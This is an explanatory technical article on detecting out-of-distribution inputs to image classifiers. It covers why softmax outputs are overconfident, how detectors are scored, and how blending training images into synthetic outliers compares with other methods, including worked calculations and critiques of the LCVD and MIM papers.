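# Mixing Training Images to Make Synthetic Outliers, Compared with Trained Generators

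## Why classifiers are trained on outliers, and what mixup is

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, perhaps five thousand photographs of cats and five thousand of trucks. A network with ten classes has ten outputs and none for "something else", so given a photograph of a bridge, it still returns cat, truck or one of the other eight, often with high confidence.

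One remedy is to add outliers, images that belong to none of the classes, to the training data and penalise the network for confident answers on them. Suitable outliers are not always available, so researchers also make synthetic ones. Some methods average training images together, which takes very little computation. Others use a generative network or a gradient search, which takes more.

### Why the confidence is high

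A classifier's confidence comes out of its last step, the softmax function. For an input $x$ the network computes one raw score, a logit $z_k$, for each of its $K$ classes, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The class probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, and the exponential turns a small lead in logits into a large lead in probability. If nine of ten logits are equal and the tenth is 3 higher, its class gets 69% of the probability; at 5 higher it gets 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, traced frequent overconfidence to the exponential's fast growth. Their classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, gave an average top probability of 91% to images of random noise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune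 (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, easily found pictures that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with 99.99% confidence, including white static labeled as a lion.

Part of the trouble lies in the architecture. Many image networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many regions and the logits are linear functions of the input within each one. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the network's weights, the top probability approaches 100% as an input moves away from the origin along a straight line. This happens because the line eventually stays inside one region, where the gaps between the logits keep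 growing. The proof does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues still concluded from it that rescaling a finished network's outputs is not enough, and they changed the training instead.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that changing a network's architecture would not fix. A network trained to classify cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two. If an airplane happens to show one of those features strongly, the network confidently labels it "cat" or "dog", because its training never required it to represent the difference between animals and aircraft.

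### Detection, and how to score it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging images that come from a different source than the training set. Images from the same source are in-distribution (ID). If a new source changes only the look of familiar classes, as when cartoons of cats replace photographs of cats, the change is called a covariate shift. A semantic shift introduces classes that the training set lacked. Work on outliers mostly concerns semantic shifts, so *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines an input as OOD if its true label lies outside the set of training labels. OOD inputs are called near if they closely resemble the training classes and far if they plainly do not. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2022) points out that an image that is OOD for one training set may be ID for another.

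The simplest detector needs only the classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel take the largest of the $K$ probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and treat a low value as a sign that the input is OOD. This can work despite the 91% on random noise because a detector only has to rank inputs, and correctly classified ID images tend to score higher still. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a general baseline that is not trivial to beat.

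Two numbers summarise how well a score separates the groups. An invented set of MSP scores shows how they work:

| Group | MSP scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID images | sixteen at 0.97 or above, then 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| 5 OOD images | 0.95, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. In this example, 20 ID images and 5 OOD images make 100 pairs. The sixteen top ID images score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 80 pairs. The ID images at 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than every OOD image except the one at 0.95, which adds eight pairs. The ID image at 0.60 scores higher than three OOD images, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 93%. Random guessing gives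 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images. Lower is better. Accepting 19 of the 20 ID images puts the threshold at 0.60. The OOD images at 0.95 and 0.70 also pass, which is two out of five, so the FPR95 is 40%. A detector can therefore have an AUROC of 93% and still accept 40% of the OOD images at this threshold.

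Papers differ on whether FPR95 treats ID or OOD images as the positive class. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. With only five OOD images, the detector has to catch all five, so it must flag every score up to 0.95. That includes four of the 20 ID images, which gives an FPR95 of 20%, compared with 40% under the other definition. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition. The AUROC is the same under both.

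### Outlier exposure

MSP takes the classifier as it is. Outlier exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, keeps the score and changes the classifier, by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss on training images $x$ with labels $y$, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the network's output on the outliers $x'$ and the uniform target, a label that gives every class the same probability $1/K$. Its minimum is $\log K$, or 2.30 with ten classes, reached when the output is exactly uniform. If the network instead puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the other nine, the cross-entropy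 is 4.15. The weight $w$ sets how much the outlier term counts. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, a value chosen so that ordinary classification accuracy would hardly drop. In most of their image experiments, they took a finished classifier and trained it under the new loss for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data. This training pushes the MSP of the outliers down towards $1/K$, and the hope is that it does the same for OOD images absent from the outlier set.

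Hein and colleagues proposed a similar two-part loss at about the same time. They penalised the logarithm of the largest probability, which is also lowest when every class has the same probability. For outliers they used blurred noise, made from random pixels in half the cases and from training images with shuffled pixels in the other half.

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because doubt about which of the $K$ labels applies is not evidence that an image comes from outside the training distribution. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large and widely used photograph collection, show objects of several classes at once, so a classifier is rightly unsure about them even though they are in-distribution. The objection is sound, but it leaves open how well low confidence works as a proxy for unfamiliarity, which has to be measured.

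How well this training works depends on the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that they need to be varied, realistic, and close enough to the ID data that the classifier can't tell them apart by a trivial cue. For classifiers of small photographs, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in the CIFAR training sets.

Few other fields have such a stockpile. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of machine sounds, where engineers can record plenty of audio from machines that run without defects but may have only a small set of outliers. For self-driving cars, outliers are hard to foresee. Li and colleagues remark that the strange inputs a car meets are different each time, and *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) warns that OE degrades when the training outliers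 do not resemble later anomalies. Zhao and colleagues address the case where there are no real outliers to train on. The case for synthesis is strongest there, since Hendrycks and colleagues favour real outliers over synthetic ones where both exist.

### Mixup and the neighbourhood of an example

The cheapest synthetic outliers descend from a technique with a different purpose. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced, is a form of data augmentation: it enlarges a training set with altered copies of its own examples so that the classifier does better on new ID images. It takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random, with their labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ written as lists of probabilities (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), and blends both with the same weight:

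$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, $x_i$ is a cat and $x_j$ is a truck. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 80 in the truck picture becomes 164, and the blend looks like a double exposure in which the cat is the stronger image. Its label is 70% cat and 30% truck. Such a blend is called a convex combination, which is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

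Mixup draws the weight $\lambda$ at random from a Beta distribution, $\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight is equally likely. Below 1, most weights are close to 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly copies of one image, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 mixup becomes ordinary training. When $\alpha$ is very large, $\lambda$ is usually close to one half. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on the CIFAR photographs and recommended values between 0.1 and 0.4 for ImageNet. The method takes a few lines of code, which shuffle a batch of images, draw a weight, and use it to average the batch with its shuffled copy.

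Zhang and colleagues justified the rule by a principle from statistical learning theory. Ideally a classifier $f$ would minimise its expected loss over the distribution from which all images come. Nobody has access to that distribution, so standard practice minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples, which is empirical risk minimisation. It checks the classifier at $n$ isolated points and nowhere between them, and a large network can satisfy it by memorising the points. In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, proposed to replace each point $x_i$ with a small cloud of probability $P_{x_i}$ around it and to minimise

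$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell\big(f(x), y_i\big)\,dP_{x_i}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The cloud may be a Gaussian, which amounts to adding random noise to the image, and shrinking its width to zero restores the empirical average. It may also consist of shifted and rotated copies, the familiar kind of augmentation. In all these cases the label $y_i$ stays put: whatever lies near a cat is a cat.

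Mixup drops the assumption that images close to a training example share its label. It takes a weighted average of two training images, which may belong to different classes, such as a cat and a truck, and averages their labels with the same weights. This should make the classifier's predictions change smoothly from one class to the next. Zhang and colleagues call the blends "virtual" training examples, and for their purpose each blend is a valid example with a correct label, even when that label is split between two classes.

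### One blend, two possible labels

Zhao and colleagues start from the opposite premise. They argue that a cat picture blended with images of other classes no longer belongs to any of the classes in the blend. They use such blends as outliers in their method, Learning from Cross-class Vicinity Distribution (LCVD). The field's terminology is also unsettled. In reviewing earlier work, Zhao and colleagues describe mixup as generating new in-distribution samples and, in the next sentence, as constructing an out-of-distribution sample.

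For an equal blend of one cat image and one truck image in a ten-class problem, the mixup target is 50% cat, 50% truck and 0% for every other class, while OE's uniform target is 10% for every class. No network can match both targets on the same input. Looking at the blend doesn't settle which target is right. A double exposure of a cat and a truck resembles an ordinary photograph containing both, which would be in-distribution, but no camera in normal use would have produced it.

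*Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ravikumar, Kodge et al., 2020) avoided the conflict by leaving out the disputed blends across classes. It blended ID images only with others of the same class and kept the class label. For the outliers, it blended images from an outside dataset with one another and with Gaussian noise, and assigned the results to an extra class reserved for OOD inputs.

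The weights and the number of images must matter too. A picture that is 95% cat and 5% truck makes a poor outlier. Zhang and colleagues also tried combining three or more images, but dropped the idea because it took more computation and didn't improve accuracy further. They tested these blends as training examples for the ordinary task, so their result doesn't show whether the blends make good outliers.

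Blending competes with two costlier sources of synthetic outliers:

- **Blending.** An average of two or more training images, with no additional model to train.
- **Trained generators.** A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images by competing against a second network, can supply images from the edge of the training distribution. Energy-based models instead draw samples from a generator implicit in the classifier's own logits. More recent systems such as *BOOD* (2025) synthesise outlying features near the boundary of the ID data and turn them into full images.
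- **Gradient search.** Starting from a noise image, an optimiser adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the classifier's confidence, and the training then penalises confidence on the result, as in the method of Hein and colleagues.

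## How averaging training images produces an outlier

To make one outlier by blending, take $M$ training images, add them pixel by pixel and divide by $M$. In LCVD, Zhao and colleagues start from a training image $x^I$, pick $M-1$ others at random and compute

$$x^{O} = \frac{1}{M}\Big(x^{I} + \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} x_i^{I}\Big)$$

LCVD gives each of the $M$ images it blends the same weight, $1/M$, instead of Mixup's random weight. If a pixel's brightness in ten images is 200, 80, 30, 150, 120, 90, 240, 60, 110 and 140, its brightness in the blend is the average, 122. LCVD makes new blends throughout training. Half of every batch, the group of images a network processes in one training step, consists of ordinary images and the other half of blends.

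*Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (Choi and Na, 2023) uses the same kind of average in Multiple Input Mixup (MIM), which fine-tunes a trained classifier for one epoch. LCVD and MIM give their blends different training targets.

The images can come from the whole training set or from the batch already in memory. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup worked equally well when each image's partner came from the same batch, and this saved reading a second batch from disk. The pseudocode below follows that approach, first for two images and then for $M$:

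```
# x: a batch of b training images     y: their class labels

# two images per outlier
p       = random_permutation(b)
outlier = 0.5 * x + 0.5 * x[p]
outlier = outlier[y != y[p]]          # drop same-class pairs

# M images per outlier
total = x
repeat M - 1 times:
    p     = random_permutation(b)
    total = total + x[p]
outlier = total / M
```

Here `x[p]` is the batch in a new random order. The two-image version drops pairs from the same class because the average of two cats may still look like a cat. In the $M$-image version the shuffles are independent, so the same photograph can enter a blend twice. With a batch of 128 and $M = 10$, about 30% of blends contain a repeat. A repeat does little harm, since that photograph then makes up 20% of the blend instead of 10%.

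### What averaging does to the pixels

Averaging lowers contrast, and the size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Fix one pixel position, and let $\mu$ be its average brightness over the training set and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. In image $i$ the pixel has brightness $x_i = \mu + d_i$, where $d_i$ is that image's deviation from the average. For any weights $w_i$ that sum to one, the blended pixel is

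$$\sum_i w_i x_i = \mu + \sum_i w_i d_i$$

The average $\mu$ passes through unchanged. The deviations partly cancel, because some images are brighter than average at that position and others darker. If the images are independent random draws, the variances of the terms $w_i d_i$ add up, which gives

$$\text{standard deviation of the blend} = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \text{or } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}} \text{ for equal weights}$$

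If a pixel has a standard deviation of 60 brightness levels across the training set, that falls to 42 across two-image blends and 19 across ten-image blends. The same calculation applies to the difference between two neighbouring pixels, so edges fade at the same rate. Unequal weights preserve more contrast. A 70/30 blend keeps 76% of the standard deviation and a 95/5 blend keeps 95%.

*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022) cites a proof by Carratino and colleagues that mixup amounts to shrinking each input towards the average, then adding a random disturbance with mean zero. In an equal blend of $M$ images, each image keeps $1/M$ of its deviation from the average, and the other $M-1$ together add a disturbance of size $\sigma\sqrt{M-1}/M$. For an image whose original deviation is $\sigma$, the ratio of the two is $1/\sqrt{M-1}$, so a single image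 stands out less as more images are blended.

| Images in the blend | Weight of each | Standard deviation, relative to one image | Strength of one image relative to the others combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The lost contrast can be restored. In *Between-class Learning for Image Classification*, Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017) trained ordinary classifiers on two-image blends, using a correction from their earlier work on mixing sounds. They subtract each image's average brightness, blend the results with weights $r$ and $1-r$, and divide by $\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}$. A fuller version, which also accounts for differences in contrast between the images, produced better classifiers than plain averaging. For ten equal weights, the simpler correction would multiply the blend's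 deviations from average brightness by 3.16. LCVD's formula has no such step, so its outliers keep the low contrast.

Averaging also limits how bright or dark a blended pixel can be. With any non-negative weights that sum to one, the pixel is never brighter than the brightest of its originals or darker than the darkest. Blends therefore fall between training images and cannot reach the far-away inputs for which Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become overconfident. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*. They average two images of different classes with equal weights and use the blends to choose which of a trained classifier's logits are useful for detection. Because they consider such blends to stay within the ID distribution, they add an equal number of artificial feature vectors,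 drawn from the unlikely regions of a Gaussian fitted to the features of the training images.

This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who treat blends as OOD, because the two groups mean different things by "inside". A blend of a cat and a truck lies within the region covered by the training images as a whole, even if it belongs to neither class.

### How many images to blend

Two-image blends are the closest to real photographs. Tokozume and colleagues found that in one of the last layers of an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the representations of equal blends of automobiles and deer fell between those of automobiles and deer, and blends of dogs and birds fell between dogs and birds. These blends are therefore candidates for near outliers, but both objects are still visible, so a network trained to give them low confidence may also become less confident about ordinary cars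 and deer.

Averaging more images makes each object harder to recognise but also makes the outliers less varied. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images give more than $10^{40}$ different sets of ten, but two ten-image blends differ by only about a third as much as two original photographs do. At $M = 100$, two blends differ by a tenth as much. In the limit, every outlier is the average of the training set, which for varied photographs is a grey blur. A network trained with only this blur as an outlier learns to give low-confidence predictions for that one input.

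Zhao and colleagues tested $M$ at 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20. They used three training sets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Mini-ImageNet (larger photographs). For each, they measured the AUROC on eight OOD datasets. At $M = 1$ the "outliers" are the training images themselves, so the network is trained both to give their labels and to reject them. At $M = 5$ they judged that the blends still resembled the originals, but from $M = 10$ upwards the blends looked clearly different. The AUROC rose with $M$, but the gains flattened near 20. They chose 10 because combining more images takes more computation and improves the AUROC little.

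They argue that blends of few images are still practically in-distribution, so training the network to reject them lowers its confidence on real ID images too, which narrows the gap that a detector relies on. The flattening also fits the contrast calculation. Going from one image to five removes 55% of the original standard deviation, while going from ten to twenty removes only another 9%.

The test includes no value of $M$ between 1 and 5, so it doesn't show how well equal blends of two images would do. Zhao and colleagues judged five-image blends by looking at sample pictures. They also compared values of $M$ on the same eight OOD datasets they used to score the finished method. Tuning on the test data can make a method look better than it is, but the effect here is probably small, since they chose 10 even though performance was still rising slightly.

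The number of images, $M$, also affects how many classes a blend contains. LCVD trains the network to reject the classes in a blend, so a blend of all ten classes would leave no class unrejected. Zhao and colleagues argue that a blend almost never covers all ten classes unless $M$ exceeds 1,000. Their proof counts the ways of dividing $M$ images among the classes and treats every division as equally likely, but random draws produce some divisions more often than others. With ten balanced classes, 20 random images cover every class 21% of the time, and 100 images almost always do. The error makes no practical difference at $M = 10$, because ten random images usually cover six or seven classes and cover all ten in only about one blend in 2,800.

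Choi and Na found a similar number of images effective: with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as training sets, blending between 5 and 10 images improved overall detection. They give no scores for the individual values, so their result does not show which number in that range works best. It suggests that five images can be enough, at least in MIM, which alters its blends further after mixing.

### When a blend is still a valid image

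A blend of two training images sometimes belongs to a real class, so it is not an outlier. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, named this problem manifold intrusion. The data manifold is the set of all valid images, each with exactly one correct label, and it occupies a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Most blends fall outside it, but a handwritten 1 averaged with a handwritten 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels that image half 1 and half 5, while real 8s in the training set are labeled 8. If the blend is identical to a real 8, no classifier can fit both labels.

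Guo and colleagues studied mixup for ordinary classification, but outlier training has the same problem. If the accidental 8 gets the uniform target, the network learns to make low-confidence predictions for 8s. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) limits the term to blends that coincide with a third class, as in this example. That definition is too narrow for outlier training, because a blend that looks like one of its source images is just as harmful.

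At its default setting, mixup gave a higher error rate than plain training on four of the eight datasets that Guo and colleagues tried. On MNIST the error rose from 0.52% to 0.57%, and on a version of ImageNet with smaller images it rose from 53.0% to 54.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the harm to intrusion, although blending can also hurt accuracy by making the training task too hard.

Their remedy, AdaMixUp, trains two components alongside the classifier. One proposes a narrow range of blending weights for each pair of images. The other, the intrusion discriminator, learns to tell blends from real images. The first component learns from the discriminator's errors to propose weights whose blends are easy to tell from real images. On CIFAR-10, the error was 5.53% with plain training, 4.24% with mixup and 3.52% with AdaMixUp. Removing the discriminator raised AdaMixUp's error to 3.83%.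 On CIFAR-100, removing it had a larger effect, raising the error from 20.97% to 24.75%, close to the 25.6% of plain training.

The mixing weights that AdaMixUp learned are more informative for making outliers than its error rates. The weights were close to one half on seven of the eight datasets, averaging between 0.48 and 0.51 on CIFAR-10. On the eighth, SVHN, one image had a weight of about 0.92. Because the method is designed to find blends that do not resemble real images, the near-equal weights give some support to the equal weights used in LCVD and by Shijo and colleagues.

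Baena and colleagues address intrusion with Local Mixup, which gives blends of images that are far apart less weight in the loss, or leaves them out. They do this because a blend of two close neighbours is less likely to contradict a real example. Reversing this rule isn't enough for outlier synthesis. Keeping only distant pairs would avoid blends that resemble both source images, but it wouldn't prevent a blend of a 1 and a 5 from looking like an 8.

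How often intrusion happens depends on the data and on $M$. Baena and colleagues analyse the extreme case of inputs that consist of a single number, where collisions are unavoidable because every value between the smallest and largest training inputs is a blend of some pair. An accidental match is far less likely for a CIFAR image, which consists of 3,072 numbers. Larger blends reduce the risk further, since a ten-image average has a third of the normal contrast and hardly resembles a sharp photograph or a crisp digit. The risk is greatest for two-image blends of simple pictures.

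Pairs from the same class are a more common source of bad outliers. A blend of two similar cats may be a realistic image of a cat, and training on it as an outlier works against the classification task. A random pair shares a class 10% of the time with $K = 10$ balanced classes and 1% of the time with 100. Imbalance raises this share. If one of ten classes holds half of the images and the other nine divide the rest equally, 28% of random pairs share a class.

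Same-class pairs are harmless for mixup, and Guo and colleagues expect them to make intrusion less likely, because the blend keeps a correct label. Outlier synthesis needs to avoid them. Shijo and colleagues pair only images of different classes, and the filter in the pseudocode does the same. Zhao and colleagues describe LCVD as combining an image with images of other classes, but their formula draws the others at random. This hardly matters at $M = 10$, since the chance that all ten images share one class is one in a billion.

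### Learning to recognise the blend

A blend of many images, by contrast, is too easy to recognise as a blend. It has low contrast and ghosting (faint overlapping outlines). A network can reduce its loss on the outliers by lowering its confidence whenever it detects these two marks, without learning anything about unfamiliar content. A photograph of a bridge has normal contrast and no ghosting, so the network would remain as confident about it as before. Hendrycks and colleagues warned about this kind of trivial cue when they asked for outliers close to the ID data.

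The intrusion discriminator in AdaMixUp shows that a network can learn such marks. It shares all but its final layers with the classifier, and its average loss on CIFAR-10 was only 0.003, so it distinguished two-image blends from real photographs almost without error. The comparison is somewhat generous, because AdaMixUp picks mixing weights that make the blends easy for the discriminator to detect. But a ten-image blend has much lower contrast than a two-image blend, which should make it even easier to spot.

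After mixing, MIM resizes each blend to 32 × 32 pixels, randomly changes its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, rotates it by up to 90 degrees in either direction, and shifts it by up to 20%. Choi and Na report that these changes significantly improve detection, but they give no scores with and without them. Randomly changing the contrast should make low contrast a less reliable sign of a blend. In their published algorithm, however, only the blends go through this processing. Rotating a square picture by 45 degrees leaves empty corners that the software has to fill, and ordinary training images have no such corners, so the filled corners may become a new shortcut for detecting blends.

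Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HiMix*, ran a control experiment on blending marks, though for a different task. Their system distinguishes AI-generated images from real photographs, whatever the images show. In training, it blends real images with generated ones and labels the results "fake". To find out whether the system was merely learning to spot blends, they replaced these with blends of two real images. They then set the detection threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of real images in one benchmark, and counted false alarms on real images from two other collections:

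| Training blends | False alarms, WildRF | False alarms, FaceForensics++ | Generated images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real with generated | 0.75% | 1.13% | 94.76% |
| Real with real | 1.07% | 1.41% | 79.56% |

The small rise in false alarms is weaker evidence than Zhou and colleagues suggest that their system relies very little on blending marks. The real images in the test were not blended, so a system that looked for ghosting would have accepted them too. The share of generated images caught fell from 94.76% to 79.56%, possibly because the real-with-real blends contain no traces of a generator and so gave the system less to learn from. The system may also have learned blending marks that are useless for recognising a complete generated image. The control can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't test whether a classifier recognises unfamiliar classes.

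Zhao and colleagues and Choi and Na both report better detection on real OOD photographs, most of which have normal contrast, so their networks must learn more than a contrast test. How much the networks rely on the contrast shortcut is still unknown. One test would be to reduce the contrast of ordinary ID photographs to a third and check whether a classifier trained on blends assigns them lower confidence. Another would be to restore the blends' contrast before training, using Tokozume and colleagues' correction, and compare the detection scores. Neither group reports either experiment.

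## What the classifier is taught to do with a blended image

Whether a blend of a cat and a truck counts as an outlier in training depends on its target, the output that gives the lowest loss for that image. Mixup uses a target that teaches the classifier about cats and trucks, while LCVD and MIM use targets that lower its confidence on similar blends.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested the effects of blending and labeling separately. They trained some classifiers with full mixup, which splits each blend's label between its two source images. They trained others on the same kind of blend but labeled each one only as the source image that contributed more to it. Full mixup improved calibration, which means that predictions made with 80% confidence came closer to being right 80% of the time. Single-label blends did not improve calibration, so the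 reduction in overconfidence depended on the split labels.

### Four targets for one blend

Suppose a classifier knows ten classes and receives an equal blend of a cat and a truck. Write $p_k$ for the probability it gives to class $k$. Four targets are in use:

| Target | Loss on the blend | Prediction with the lowest loss | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup's soft label | $-\frac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{cat}}-\frac{1}{2}\log p_{\text{truck}}$ | 50% cat, 50% truck | 0.69 |
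| Uniform target (MIM) | $-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k}\log p_k$ | 10% for every class | 2.30 |
| Complementary label (LCVD) | $-\log(1-p_y)$, where $y$ is cat or truck at random | 0% cat, 0% truck, any split among the other eight | 0 |
| Extra class | $-\log p_{11}$ | 100% for an eleventh class, "outlier" | 0 |

A complementary label names a class that an image does not belong to. Zhao and colleagues chose this kind of label because the correct label for a blend is hard to define, whereas they assume that all the classes in the blend are wrong. LCVD picks one of those classes at random and penalises any probability the network assigns to it. If it picks "cat" for a blend of a cat and a truck, a prediction of 100% truck incurs no penalty in that training step. Over many similar blends, LCVD picks both classes, so the average loss is lowest when both probabilities are zero.

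The next table gives the loss for four possible predictions, with the complementary loss averaged over the two picks. It omits the extra class, which needs an eleventh output.

| Prediction for the blend | Mixup | Uniform | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% cat, 1% for each other class | 2.35 | 4.15 | 1.21 |
| 46% cat, 46% truck, 1% for each other class | 0.78 | 3.84 | 0.62 |
| 10% for every class | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
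| 91% dog, 1% for each other class | 4.61 | 4.15 | 0.01 |

The last row shows a weakness of the complementary label. A network that confidently classifies the blend as a dog has a lower loss than one that assigns 10% to every class, even though outlier training is meant to prevent such confident errors. The uniform target penalises a 91% probability for dog as heavily as a 91% probability for cat.

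In a single gradient step, the complementary loss lowers the logit of the rejected class in proportion to that class's probability, and raises the other logits in proportion to their own probabilities. Suppose the output is 60% cat, 30% dog and 1.25% for each of the other eight classes. If LCVD rejects "cat", dog's logit receives 75% of the total increase. If it rejects "truck", the logits barely change, because truck's probability is only 1.25%. The uniform target would lower the logits of both cat and dog and raise the other eight.

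### Why the complementary label can still lower confidence

The complementary label does favour low confidence when the network can't tell which classes went into a blend. Any class is then equally likely to be the rejected one, and the average loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log(1-p_k)$$

The curve $-\log(1-p)$ gets steeper as $p$ grows, so concentrating probability on one class raises the average loss. The average is lowest when every class gets $1/K$, which is also the best prediction under the uniform target. Ten-image blends come close to this situation, since each source image has a weight of only 10%.

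The pressure towards a uniform output weakens as the number of classes grows. Take a network that can't identify the sources and puts 91% on one class, dividing the rest equally. The table shows how much higher its loss is than that of a uniform output:

| Number of classes | Complementary label | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 2.33 |

With 100 classes, a confident guess is rarely the rejected class, so the complementary label hardly penalises it. A ten-image blend contains nine or ten different classes on average, so about 90 go unpenalised. Zhao and colleagues only used training sets with ten classes, so their experiments don't show whether LCVD still works with 100 or 1,000. Choi and Na did test the uniform target on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

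### How many classes a blend leaves out

LCVD's Theorem 1, the claim that a blend of up to 1,000 images almost never includes every class, rests on the counting error described earlier. The proof lists the ways to divide the images into groups but ignores which images go in which group. Ten images can be divided in 42 ways, from one group of ten to ten groups of one. Nine of these have exactly four groups, more than have any other number of groups, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that a ten-image blend most often contains four classes. This count gives one group of ten the same weight as ten groups of one, even though ten images can all come from the same class in only ten ways, one for each class, and from ten different classes in 3,628,800 ways.

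If the classes are balanced and the draws independent, the inclusion-exclusion formula gives the correct probability that a blend contains every class:

$$P(\text{all } K \text{ classes}) = \sum_{j=0}^{K}(-1)^j\binom{K}{j}\Big(1-\frac{j}{K}\Big)^M$$

The sum starts at 1 and subtracts, for each class, the chance that it is missing. Blends that lack two classes then count twice, so the next term adds them back, and the later terms make similar corrections. For ten classes the two methods give:

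| Images in the blend | Chance of all ten classes, by the proof's counting | Chance under independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 7.9% | 21% |
| 50 | 27% | 95% |
| 100 | 47% | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 92% | practically 100% |

The theorem is therefore wrong for most of the range it covers, though not at the $M = 10$ that LCVD uses. A ten-image blend most often contains seven classes (36% of blends) or six (35%). Only 1.7% of blends contain exactly four. A typical blend therefore leaves three or four classes free, instead of the six that the proof suggests.

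The training method doesn't depend on the theorem. If a blend contained all ten classes, LCVD would be equally likely to reject any of them, and the average loss would be lowest for a uniform output. If a blend lacks exactly one class, as 44% do at $M = 20$, the loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the missing class. A network that could identify every class in a blend would therefore learn to be highly confident on these blends. Zhao and colleagues found that detection still improved slightly when they increased the number of images per blend from 10 to 20, which suggests that their networks could not identify the classes that well.

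### Fine-tuning with LCVD and MIM

Both methods start from a finished classifier and continue training it, which is called fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues first train a ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001. LCVD then repeats four steps at a constant rate of 0.001 until training converges:

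1. Fill half of a batch with ordinary training images and their labels.
2. Fill the other half with ten-image blends. For each blend, pick one of the classes it contains as the class to reject.
3. Add up the losses, with equal weight for ordinary images and blends:

$$-\sum_{i}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;-\;\sum_{j}\log\big(1-p_{y_j}(x_j^{O})\big)$$

4. Adjust the weights to reduce this sum.

Two signs in the published paper are misprints. The general form of the loss has a plus where the formula above has its second minus, and the pseudocode adds the gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it. If an implementation copied only the first error, the network would learn to predict the classes it should reject.

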